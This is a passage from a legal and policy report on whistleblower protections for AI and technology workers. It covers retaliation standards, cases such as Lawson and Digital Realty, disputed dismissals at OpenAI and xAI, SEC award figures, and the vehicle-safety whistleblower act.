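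New York's highest court declined to create any such exception in 1983 and left the question to the legislature. Since 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected workers, including many independent contractors, who tell a supervisor or public body about what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It goes further than California's section 1102.5 in one respect, because the danger does not have to involve a violation of law. A warning like Kim's about biological weapons would fit the New York wording better.

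### Knowledge, harm and timing

A worker must also show that the employer knew about the report. This can be hard at a large company, where the manager who orders a dismissal may be several steps removed from the person who received the complaint. Kim's account avoids this problem because he says that Ba both rejected his proposals and fired him. This part of his claim depends on what Ba knew, which is another reason we can learn little about the lawsuit from Castillo Madrid's testimony.

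Anonymous reporting can make retaliation harder to prove. A worker who uses an anonymous hotline is less likely to suffer retaliation, but if her manager guesses that she made the report and fires her, the company can deny having known. She then has to prove that her manager had identified her.

Dismissal plainly counts as harm. Lesser measures are open to argument, because under *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal* (2005) an employer's action must materially affect the terms or conditions of the job. A demotion usually does. It is less clear whether a researcher could sue if her company cut her share of computing time or stopped inviting her to launch meetings, although either could keep her from doing useful work on a project.

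The worker must then show that the report caused the harm. Employers rarely write down that they are firing someone for complaining, so courts rely heavily on timing. California's SB 497, in force since January 2024, gives timing more weight. If an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of protected activity, the law presumes retaliation until the employer produces evidence of another reason. The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which also covers retaliation for whistleblowing under section 1102.5, so a careful lawyer would plead both sections.

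The presumption could help Kim if any of his complaints in the summer of 2025 qualified as protected, but it would not help if they did not allege lawbreaking. Employers can also avoid the presumption by waiting. If a manager gives an engineer a poor review four months after a complaint, the presumption does not apply, although the engineer may still prove in other ways that the complaint led to the review.

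### Proving the real reason

Most of these cases depend on the employer's stated reason for the dismissal. Under at-will employment, a company does not need a good reason. It can defend itself by proving that it dismissed the worker for being difficult, for disagreeing about strategy, or because a reorganization had eliminated the job. Courts use different rules to decide whether such a reason defeats the claim.

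The stricter rule is the but-for test, which requires the worker to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. The report does not have to be the only cause of the firing. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) for retaliation claims under the main federal employment discrimination law.

The contributing-factor test is easier on the worker. She must show that her report played some part in the decision, and the employer must then show that it would have acted anyway. Under California's version, section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, the worker must show only that her claim is more likely true than not, but the employer must prove its defense by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the defense is highly probable.

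*Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) shows why the standard of proof matters. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong shade so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. Lawson reported this, and PPG later fired him, citing poor sales. A federal trial judge ruled for PPG under an older test that required Lawson to prove the sales explanation was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that the judge should have used section 1102.6. A worker can now win under section 1102.5 even if the employer's reason is true, provided that the report also contributed to the dismissal and the employer cannot prove it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

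The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower provision in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray, a research strategist, had told his supervisor that UBS's traders were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him soon afterward and said it was cutting staff. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not required him to prove that UBS acted with retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not need to prove this. A manager violates the law if an employee's report helped bring about the dismissal, even if the manager sincerely believes that the employee would be happier elsewhere.

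In February 2025, 13 years after UBS dismissed Murray, the appeals court again threw out the verdict in his favor, this time because the jury instructions had defined "contributing factor" too loosely. It ordered a new trial.

Suppose a jury is sure that a tester's report played some part in her dismissal, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. She loses under the but-for test because the report more likely than not made no difference. She wins under the contributing-factor test because a 60 percent chance is well short of clear and convincing evidence. In Texas, she would have no claim.

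Kim's case may involve two standards, because section 1102.6 does not govern *Tameny* claims. In *Tameny* claims, California juries decide whether the forbidden reason was a substantial motivating reason, which requires more than a contributing factor.

### Two disputed dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety executive Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led product policy. TechSpot reports that she had opposed ChatGPT's planned "adult mode," which Sam Altman had announced the previous October as a way to allow mature conversations. According to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, she called OpenAI's accusation of sexual discrimination against a male colleague "absolutely false." OpenAI praised her work and denied that the issues she had raised played any part in her dismissal.

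The sequence of events fits retaliation, but it also fits a company that received a complaint about an executive who happened to be in a policy dispute. Unlike outsiders, a court could order OpenAI to produce its investigation file, find out who knew of her objections, and compare her treatment with that of other executives who faced similar complaints.

She would also need to have made a protected disclosure. Objecting that adult mode was a bad idea would not qualify under section 1102.5, since companies may lawfully offer sexual content to adults. Reporting that the company's safeguards would let through illegal material involving children might qualify. An executive could easily raise both points in one meeting, and OpenAI could then say that it had lost patience with her objection to adult mode but had listened to her report about the safeguards.

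In a later dispute with a different stated reason, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust," according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that they had been involved in investigating a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

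This reason is especially hard on whistleblowers because safety reports often contain sensitive information. An employer may legitimately dismiss someone who copies secret files for no good purpose. But a worker who gathers evidence for a report may break the same rule, and the employer can then cite the rule without mentioning the report. The researchers also argued that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

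### What a dismissed engineer stands to lose

A worker who proves retaliation under section 1102.5 can recover lost pay and benefits, and a judge may order the employer to cover her legal fees. She can also receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000, which is very small compared with an AI engineer's pay. With a *Tameny* claim, she may also recover punitive damages. Courts subtract from lost pay what the worker earns elsewhere, or could have earned with reasonable effort. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, shortly before he sued, so his salary there would probably reduce any award for lost pay.

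The following figures are invented but plausible for an engineer with a good case. She earns $300,000 a year and has $1.2 million in unvested equity. After her dismissal, she is out of work for nine months and loses $225,000 in salary. Her next employer grants her $500,000 in equity, which is $700,000 less than she forfeited. Her total loss is $925,000.

Assume that she pays $30,000 in expenses however the case ends, and that her lawyer takes 40 percent of any settlement. If she wins at trial, the employer pays her lawyer separately. The chances in the table are guesses.

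| Outcome | Chance | Payment | What she keeps | Value weighted by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case fails | 20% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Settlement | 60% | $370,000 | $222,000 | $133,200 |
| Win at trial | 20% | $925,000 | $925,000 | $185,000 |

The weighted values add up to $318,200, or $288,200 after expenses. On average, she recovers a little under a third of her loss and ends up about $637,000 poorer than if she had kept quiet and kept her job. If settlements stayed the same, a win at trial would have to be worth about $4.1 million for her to break even on average. Punitive damages could produce an award that large, but to get them she would have to prove malice, fraud or oppression by clear and convincing evidence.

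Any such estimate is unstable when it includes equity, because a private company's shares may become worthless or multiply in value, and the parties will disagree about which date's price to use. Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market debut, which Reuters described as the largest ever, so the price of any equity he can claim may matter more than his lost salary.

A worker on a visa has more at stake. Someone with an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. The engineer in the example needed nine months to find work. If she had to leave and then worked abroad for two years at $200,000 a year less, her loss would rise to about $1.3 million. A court could perhaps compensate her for some of that, but it could not restore her immigration status. Her employer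 does not have to threaten her, because she already knows about the deadline.

Delay also favors the employer, because a company can treat a long case as an ordinary legal expense while a former employee has to explain the lawsuit at job interviews. Kim sued about nine months after his dismissal, well within the time California allows, but the wait after filing can be much longer. In an earlier case in the same court, the researcher Satrajit Chatterjee sued Google in May 2022 after a dispute over its published claims about using AI to design computer chips. He too relied on section 1102.5 and the public-policy exception. The case still had no trial date nine months later, when he filed Chatterjee (2023), *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*.

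Some workers never reach a public courtroom because they have agreed to arbitration. SpaceX tried to keep eight former employees out of court after they said it had fired them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged social media posts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that they could sue, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. They benefited from a federal exception to arbitration for sexual harassment disputes. An engineer who complains about a chatbot's answers on weapons has no equivalent exception, so if Kim signed an arbitration agreement, the companies could try to enforce it.

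Gantt accepts that a worker dismissed for disclosing a serious risk might win a public-policy claim, but argues that the law must assure employees that they will not lose their jobs in the first place. California allows a worker to ask for a temporary court order while her case is pending, but judges still need some evidence before they order a company to take back an engineer who would have access to its most valuable secrets. The jury in Kim's case may have to decide whether his beliefs about Grok were reasonable, but a victory would not change the product, because no one in court is responsible for making it safer.

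### The employers' case

Employers have serious reasons to defend at-will employment and a demanding standard of proof. AI companies reorganize often, and their managers must choose between competent people who disagree. An executive who keeps fighting a launch after the company has decided to proceed may be right about the risk and still be impossible to work with. If every dismissal of such an executive could lead to a trial, managers would keep people they should let go, and judges with no engineering background would review product decisions. The Pennsylvania court had much the same worry in Geary's case.

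Employers also fear that workers will use complaints to protect themselves from legitimate dismissal. In *Nassar*, the Supreme Court imagined an employee who knows he is about to be fired for poor performance and makes an unfounded discrimination charge so that the firing will look like retaliation. The problem is worse on safety teams, whose members raise concerns constantly. If a court treated each concern as protected, almost any dismissal from such a team would fall within California's 90-day period, and the company would need unusually good records to defend itself, so a small company with an honest reason but poor paperwork could lose.

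These arguments justify some filter on claims, but they do not all support the same one. Requiring the worker to reasonably believe what she reports already excludes invented complaints. The but-for test also excludes many honest ones, because the worker must prove what her employer would have done if she had not made the report, and the employer has the emails, the performance reviews and the witnesses. Requiring the company to prove its own reason for acting against her seems fairer. It is harder to say whether the company should need clear and convincing evidence, since a company that is probably telling the truth can still lose under that standard.

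The economic evidence gives employers limited support. *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) compared American states as their courts adopted different exceptions to at-will employment. Employment fell in states that began to treat an employer's informal assurances of job security as binding contracts. The paper found no robust effect on employment or wages from the public-policy exception, the one a whistleblower would use.

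## Finance: Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Congress has done more for whistleblowers in finance than in most other private industries. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets employees of public companies challenge retaliation for reporting fraud, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 pays people whose information helps the SEC win a case. Technology workers have tried to use both laws because no whistleblower law is specific to their industry.

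### Enron and the 2008 crisis

Enron, an energy-trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to keep debt off its books. That August, a vice president named Sherron Watkins had warned the chairman that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals." Soon afterward, one of Enron's outside lawyers wrote to the company about the risks of firing an employee who made such a report, noting that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron kept Watkins on, but the Senate Judiciary Committee later cited the lawyer's message as evidence that people who saw fraud at public companies had too little protection. In June 2002 the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted misstating $3.8 billion in expenses, and Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley the following month.

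The act gave employees a remedy after retaliation but no incentive to risk reporting. It also did not ensure that the SEC would use good information. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, had been telling SEC staff since 2000 that the investment manager Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, but they failed to stop it before Madoff confessed in December 2008. By then, the collapse of the mortgage market had shown that bank employees knew much about bad loans that investors and regulators did not. Congress responded in 2010 with a reward program. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, quotes the Senate Banking Committee's reasoning that whistleblowers risk "career suicide" and that the government should pay them amply for taking that risk.

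### Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley

The act's main whistleblower provision, section 806, applies to companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file reports with it. The current text, reproduced in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, also covers credit rating agencies and any subsidiary whose results appear in a public company's consolidated accounts. Dodd-Frank added subsidiaries, which the original text, in the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), did not mention. Their inclusion matters for AI companies with large parents. A stock listing like the one SpaceX planned for June 2026 would bring xAI's engineers under section 806, but Devin Kim had lost his job nine months before that date.

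A worker must reasonably believe that she is reporting one of six things: mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of a federal law against defrauding shareholders. Wire fraud is potentially the most useful to an engineer, because it covers schemes to obtain money by deception over a phone line or the internet. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), two employees of a drug-testing company said they had lost their jobs for reporting falsified clinical trial data. The Labor Department's appeals board let their case proceed and held that a report of mail or wire fraud need not concern shareholders. On that reading, the law could protect an engineer who reports that her company lies to paying customers about a safety feature. Not all federal courts have accepted this reading, and even under it, the law would not cover a report of a danger that the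 company has never lied about.

Section 806 protects a worker who reports to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company with authority to investigate. The Ninth Circuit ruled in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) that section 806 does not protect leaks to the press. Boeing had fired two of its auditors after they told a Seattle reporter about weak controls over the company's computer systems.

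An employee who wins is entitled to reinstatement with her old seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The statute does not provide punitive damages. It overrides arbitration agreements.

### The OSHA complaint

Sarbanes-Oxley borrowed its procedure from a whistleblower law for airline workers, which is why OSHA, a workplace safety agency, investigates firings of workers who reported accounting fraud. A worker has 180 days from the retaliation, or from the day she learned of it, to file a complaint with OSHA. Dodd-Frank extended this deadline from 90 days.

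OSHA first checks whether the complaint describes a protected report and a plausible link to the retaliation. If it does, the employer responds, and an investigator interviews witnesses, reviews documents, and applies the contributing-factor test. If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated, it can order reinstatement even while the employer appeals. Either side can ask for a full hearing before a Labor Department judge, then appeal to the department's appeals board and then to a federal appeals court.

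If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, she can start again in federal district court and ask for a jury. OSHA calls this a "kick-out."

Few complainants win a ruling from OSHA. Adding up OSHA's annual figures for fiscal years 2018 through 2023 gives 803 outcomes in Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
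|---|---|---|
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 | 58% |
| The parties settled | 156 | 19% |
| The worker moved to federal court | 89 | 11% |
| The worker withdrew | 83 | 10% |
| OSHA found for the worker | 9 | 1% |

OSHA counts settlements as favorable to the worker, which brings the success rate to about 21 percent. A 2009 GAO audit found the same rate across all of OSHA's whistleblower laws, and nearly all of those favorable outcomes were also settlements. These figures do not measure how often companies retaliate. A dismissal may mean only that the worker filed late or reported the wrong kind of misconduct, and a settlement may be small. Workers with strong cases and good lawyers may also be the most likely to move to federal court, and OSHA does not count the outcomes there. Still, federal investigators found in a worker's favor only nine times in six years.

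The law gives OSHA 60 days to investigate, but OSHA generally takes much longer. The Department of Labor's inspector general found that investigations averaged about nine months across all the whistleblower laws OSHA enforces (Department of Labor OIG, 2020). Some cases take years. Eileen Foster, who led fraud investigations at the mortgage lender Countrywide, lost her job in September 2008, shortly after Bank of America bought the company. OSHA ruled in her favor in September 2011 and ordered the bank to reinstate her and pay about $930,000.

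OSHA's workload per employee has since grown. Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, reports in *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while new cases per employee rose from about 22 to 29 over roughly the same period. The White House budget for fiscal 2027 proposed moving most of OSHA's whistleblower functions to an expanded Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. Sarbanes-Oxley is among the laws affected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns*. That office would get 38 of the 114 employees, roughly in proportion to its share of the cases, so the move would not by itself relieve the shortage. Specialists in financial cases might work faster than investigators who also handle complaints about ladders and chemical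 exposure, but the department has not explained how the office would operate.

### Employees of contractors

Section 806 forbids retaliation by a public company's "contractor, subcontractor, or agent," and for years courts disagreed about whether this protected the contractor's own staff. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court decided that it did. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. Lawson had raised concerns that the funds' expenses were overstated, and Zang had questioned a draft disclosure to investors. The funds were public companies, but like most mutual funds they had no employees, so a rule that covered only a public company's own employees would have protected nobody who worked on the funds.

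Six justices agreed on the result. The three dissenters objected that a babysitter could now bring a federal case against a parent who worked for a public company. The majority thought such suits unlikely and did not settle how far the protection extends. Lower courts have since tended to require that the alleged fraud involve the public company, or at least the contractor's work for it.

*Lawson* could help some technology workers at private companies, because many of these companies supply public ones. For example, OpenAI provides models to Microsoft. An OpenAI tester who reported that Microsoft was deceiving its shareholders about those models would have a reasonable argument under *Lawson*. Her argument would be much weaker if she reported that OpenAI was deceiving its own private investors.

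### How the SEC pays for information

Dodd-Frank created a whistleblower office and a reward program at the SEC. Anyone with relevant information can submit a tip, including people who have never worked for the company they are reporting. A whistleblower who wants to remain anonymous must file through a lawyer, who knows her identity and deals with the SEC for her. The whistleblower must identify herself to the SEC before it pays an award, but the agency does not publish her name.

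According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower qualifies for an award by voluntarily providing original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC must then pay her and any other successful claimants a total of between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects. It pays awards from a fund that it finances with sanctions, so they do not come out of the money it returns to injured investors.

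Suppose the SEC orders a company to pay $20 million and collects $12 million. The award must be between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. Within that range, the SEC considers how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped, and it can reduce the award if she took part in the misconduct or waited unreasonably long. Since December 2020, it has presumed that a claimant who did neither should receive the full 30 percent if that is $5 million or less. In this example she would probably get $3.6 million, far more than the roughly $637,000 that the engineer in the earlier calculation lost on average by speaking up.

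However, she would be paid only if the sanctions were collected. One whistleblower in fiscal 2025 had identified key witnesses and documents and saved SEC staff a good deal of time, but the SEC had collected nothing when it approved the award, so it paid nothing.

Dodd-Frank has its own remedy for retaliation, which is better for the worker than Sarbanes-Oxley's in several ways. The worker can sue in federal court without going to OSHA, usually has six years to do so, and can recover double back pay. For the engineer who lost $225,000 in salary, that would be $450,000, although she and the company would probably argue about whether unvested stock counts as pay. But Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on forced arbitration does not cover Dodd-Frank retaliation claims, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that an employer could send one to an arbitrator.

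### *Digital Realty* and the order of reports

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited that remedy to people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data center owner Digital Realty, said the company had fired him for telling senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not contacted the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. The SEC's rules would have let him sue under Dodd-Frank, but the Court unanimously rejected them because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information "to the Commission." In 2020 the SEC changed its rules to match and now requires that the worker report to it in writing before the retaliation.

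Most employees first take a problem to their manager. If the company fires an employee for this before she has reported to the SEC, she has no claim under Dodd-Frank, even if she writes to the SEC the same day. She can still bring a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley if the company is public and she files within 180 days, but employees of private companies usually have no claim under either law.

A worker who reports internally can also lose her chance at an SEC award. If she brings the SEC the same information within 120 days of her internal report, the SEC treats her as having come forward on the earlier date. A woman known in court as Jane Doe missed that deadline. She complained inside her company, as companies ask employees to do. The company told the government, and the SEC investigated and won a penalty. Doe said her complaint had led to that result, but she submitted her allegations to the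 SEC and asked for an award only afterward. The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the SEC's refusal to pay her. The decision was unsigned and unpublished, as Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award* (2026) notes, so its value as precedent is limited.

Whistleblowers who go to the press first can also miss out on SEC awards. In a separate case that month, the D.C. Circuit ruled against a man whose disclosures to the news media had led to a successful SEC action (Rogers, 2026). The SEC had denied him an award, although congressional and SEC staff had contacted him and he had repeatedly agreed to help. Courthouse News reports that two other whistleblowers received $12 million in the same matter. A similar dispute has reached the Eleventh Circuit, where the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, argued in a brief that the SEC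 itself has recognized how much its enforcement work owes to journalists (NWC, 2026). These cases matter to technology workers because several, including the former OpenAI employees who gave documents to Vox, got results from reporters sooner than from any agency.

### Tips and awards since 2023

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. The law firm Orrick (2026) cites a record 53,753 for the same year, but that figure also includes complaints and referrals from other sources. By either count, very few tips lead to an award. The SEC made awards to 48 people that year and denied them to 275.

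Awards have also shrunk since 2023. The figures for the first three years are from Wang, and those for 2026 are from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

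The 2023 total is a poor baseline because it includes a single award of $279 million, the largest in the program's history. The averages are misleading for 2026 as well. The SEC had awarded $88 million by August, when Wang calculated that three people had received nearly 90 percent of it and that the typical award was under $500,000. An award of that size might not cover what an AI engineer with a large equity grant gave up.

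The SEC decided 24 whistleblower award claims in the first three months of fiscal 2026 and denied all of them, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Smoak, who works at a firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC has become stingier but still supports the program. In May, the D.C. Circuit ordered the SEC to reconsider a denial that the agency had not adequately explained, according to Corso's *DC Circ. Says SEC Whistleblower Denial Doesn't Pass Muster* (2026).

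Future awards depend on the sanctions the SEC wins now, and these have fallen. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, down from $8.2 billion two years earlier. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every 2026 case and the SEC collected every dollar, awards at the maximum rate would total about $329 million. The agency also has fewer people to read tips. Outten & Golden (2026), another firm that represents employees, cites a 17 percent cut in the SEC's headcount during fiscal 2025.

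Whistleblowers wait years for a decision on an award, so an engineer who loses her job cannot count on one to pay her rent. The SEC has to investigate, win or settle the case, and let any appeals end before it invites claims. Claimants then have 90 days to apply, after which SEC staff make a preliminary determination and the commissioners issue a final order. No statute sets a deadline for these last steps. The man who first went to the press spent about three years on his court appeal alone.

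### Frances Haugen's complaints

Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who worked on misinformation, left the company in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. Much of what they described was harmful but apparently legal. In one internal survey, 13.5 percent of teenage girls who responded said that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made thoughts of suicide worse. No federal agency was responsible for receiving that information.

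That September, Haugen's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit, filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. In each, they compared Facebook's public statements with its internal research and argued that the company had misled investors. For example, Facebook had publicized that, of the hate speech it removed, its own systems had found more than 90 percent before any user complained. According to an estimate in an internal document, the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of the hate speech on its platform. Both numbers could be true, because the first is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed and the second is a share of all hate speech on the platform. The lawyers argued that investors who heard only the first number would get a false picture.

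This approach gave Haugen a regulator with subpoena power and an established way of receiving documents. Writing to the SEC made her a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank, and Rule 21F-17 barred Facebook from using her confidentiality agreement to stop her from communicating with SEC staff. She could also have stayed anonymous, but she chose to appear on *60 Minutes* and, on October 5, before a Senate subcommittee. Facebook responded that she had misrepresented its research and that it had invested heavily in safety.

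The disadvantage was that the SEC could consider only whether Facebook had deceived investors about something material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Under this test, harm to users matters mainly through its effect on the company's value. One of Haugen's complaints concerned Facebook's neglect of users abroad and its contribution to ethnic violence. A failure that leads to deaths in a country where a company earns almost no advertising revenue may have little effect on its share price. Another complaint alleged that Facebook overstated its number of users by failing to account for duplicates. This was probably the allegation that least alarmed the public and the easiest to fit into securities law.

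The remedies have the same limitation. The SEC can fine a company and make it correct its disclosures, but it cannot order changes to a recommendation algorithm. A company that admitted to investors that its product hurt some teenagers could satisfy the SEC without changing the product. By 2025 the SEC had announced no case against Facebook based on Haugen's complaints. Other institutions did more with her documents. Facebook suspended work on a version of Instagram for children two weeks after The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on the documents. In 2023 dozens of state attorneys general sued the company, by then called Meta, over harm to young users, relying largely on consumer-protection law.

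Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, also complained to the SEC, as well as to the FTC and the Justice Department, in July 2022, alleging that the company had concealed serious weaknesses in how it protected users' data. His complaint suited the FTC unusually well because Twitter had been under an FTC order since 2011 that required it to maintain a security program. Breaching that order would be illegal whether or not investors cared about the breach. Few AI developers are under such an order.

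### Private companies

Haugen and Zatko both worked for public companies, which regularly make statements to investors in annual reports, earnings calls and securities filings. An employee can compare those statements with what she sees at work. A private company makes most of its claims to a small group of investors in confidential meetings and documents, so a safety tester may know that a model failed its tests but never learn whether the company lied to investors about it.

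Securities law still applies to private companies when they sell shares. In April 2025 the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company, with raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed purchases that human workers were processing by hand. An insider who reported a similar fraud to the SEC could seek an award and would have Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation. But Nate allegedly overstated what its technology could do. An engineer who believes that her company's model is dangerously capable has almost the opposite complaint, and investors might welcome the capability that worries her.

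Theranos, the private blood-testing company, shows the difference a specialized regulator makes. In September 2015, Erika Cheung, a former Theranos laboratory worker, wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. Inspectors visited that autumn and found problems that endangered patients, and in July 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate. The SEC did not charge Theranos with defrauding investors until March 2018. The laboratory regulator could test whether the laboratory met federal standards without knowing what Theranos had told its shareholders. A worker with similar evidence about an AI model can report it to the SEC but has no equivalent of the laboratory regulator.

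### Whether rewards improve detection

The SEC had awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by September 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The agency pays only for information that contributed to a successful case, so it has found a good deal of their information useful. The total does not show how many of these people would have come forward without the money, or how many frauds the SEC would have found on its own.

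Before Dodd-Frank, some states already offered rewards that could apply to corporate fraud when state pension funds held a company's shares. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies whose employees already had this incentive with companies for which Dodd-Frank created a new one. They estimated that the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by about 12 to 22 percent in the companies with the new incentive, relative to the others. Researchers cannot observe undetected fraud directly, so the estimate depends on how well Berger and Lee measured it. It also covers only accounting fraud, where investigators have established standards for judging whether a company lied.

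Call and colleagues (2018) examined enforcement actions for financial misreporting and found larger penalties and longer prison sentences in cases that involved whistleblowers. The whistleblowers may have supplied better evidence, or they may have been more willing to report the worst frauds. Most of the cases also predate the reward program, so the finding is clearer support for listening to insiders than for paying them. In 2014, British financial regulators, unconvinced by the American experience, told Parliament they had seen no evidence that rewards would increase the number or quality of reports.

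Weak tips take time to read, and two people can evidently generate 12,000 in a year. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three frivolous award claims from seeking awards, and it barred five in fiscal 2025, but they can still send tips. Private lawyers screen out some weak tips, since a lawyer working for a share of the award has no reason to take a hopeless case. Platt's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023) finds that a small group of experienced lawyers, some of them former SEC officials, represent a disproportionate share of the winners. This may be because they choose better cases or because SEC staff take their clients more seriously. The second explanation would put an engineer with good evidence but no such lawyer at a disadvantage.

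Employers' main objection in 2010 was that rewards would lead workers to bypass compliance departments. The objection deserves some weight, because internal reporting does seem to help. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million reports to companies' internal hotlines and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. The SEC responded to employers by creating the 120-day window and allowing larger awards for people who use internal systems. In fiscal 2021, it reported that more than three quarters of the insiders who received awards had first raised the problem at work or believed that a supervisor already knew. Award recipients may differ from other people who sent tips, but the figure is evidence against widespread bypassing of compliance departments.

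*Digital Realty* probably gives employees a stronger reason to bypass their compliance department than the SEC's awards do. An employee deciding whether to speak to her manager cannot count on an award, but a lawyer can tell her with confidence that she will lose the chance of double back pay if the company fires her before she reports to the SEC. In March 2025, Senators Chuck Grassley and Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill that would extend Dodd-Frank's retaliation remedy to internal reports, bar forced arbitration of these claims, and generally give the SEC one year to make an initial decision on an award.

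## Vehicles: the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act

An engineer at a car company can report a dangerous part directly to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle faults and can order a manufacturer to recall its cars. Since 2015 NHTSA has also been able to pay her for the information. Among existing American laws, this is probably the closest model for a technology worker who is worried about the product itself. Frances Haugen's lawyers, by contrast, had to present harm to teenagers as a deception of investors, because the SEC was the best regulator they could find.

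### What counts as a defect

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 lets NHTSA act when a vehicle breaks a federal safety standard. NHTSA can also act when a vehicle meets every standard but has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, injury or death, so an engineer who finds a dangerous fault can report it even if no standard covers it. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors (GM) trucks, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove such a defect by showing a significant number of failures in ordinary use, without identifying the engineering cause.

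A manufacturer that learns of a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA, and it must then notify owners and fix the vehicles free of charge. If the manufacturer does not, NHTSA can investigate, order a recall and seek civil penalties. Most manufacturers agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one. NHTSA relies heavily on what it learns after a car is on the road because it does not "preapprove new technologies or vehicle systems," as it told Fortune (2025).

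In 2014 GM recalled millions of cars whose ignition switches could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, about a decade after its engineers first noticed the problem. *Senate Report 114-13* notes that this delay and slow investigations of Takata airbags led Congress and the public to question how effective NHTSA's defect office was. Senator John Thune proposed paying insiders for information. He modeled his bill on the SEC and Internal Revenue Service rewards for tips, according to the National Whistleblower Center (2023). Congress passed it in December 2015 as part of a transportation law that also tripled the maximum fine for a related series of violations, to $105 million.

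### How the award works

The act is in section 30172 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Whistleblower incentives and protections*. It applies to employees and contractors of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships, and NHTSA also accepts reports from former employees and contractors. They must voluntarily provide information about a defect, a breach of a safety standard, or a failure to make a notification or report required by law. The problem must be likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.

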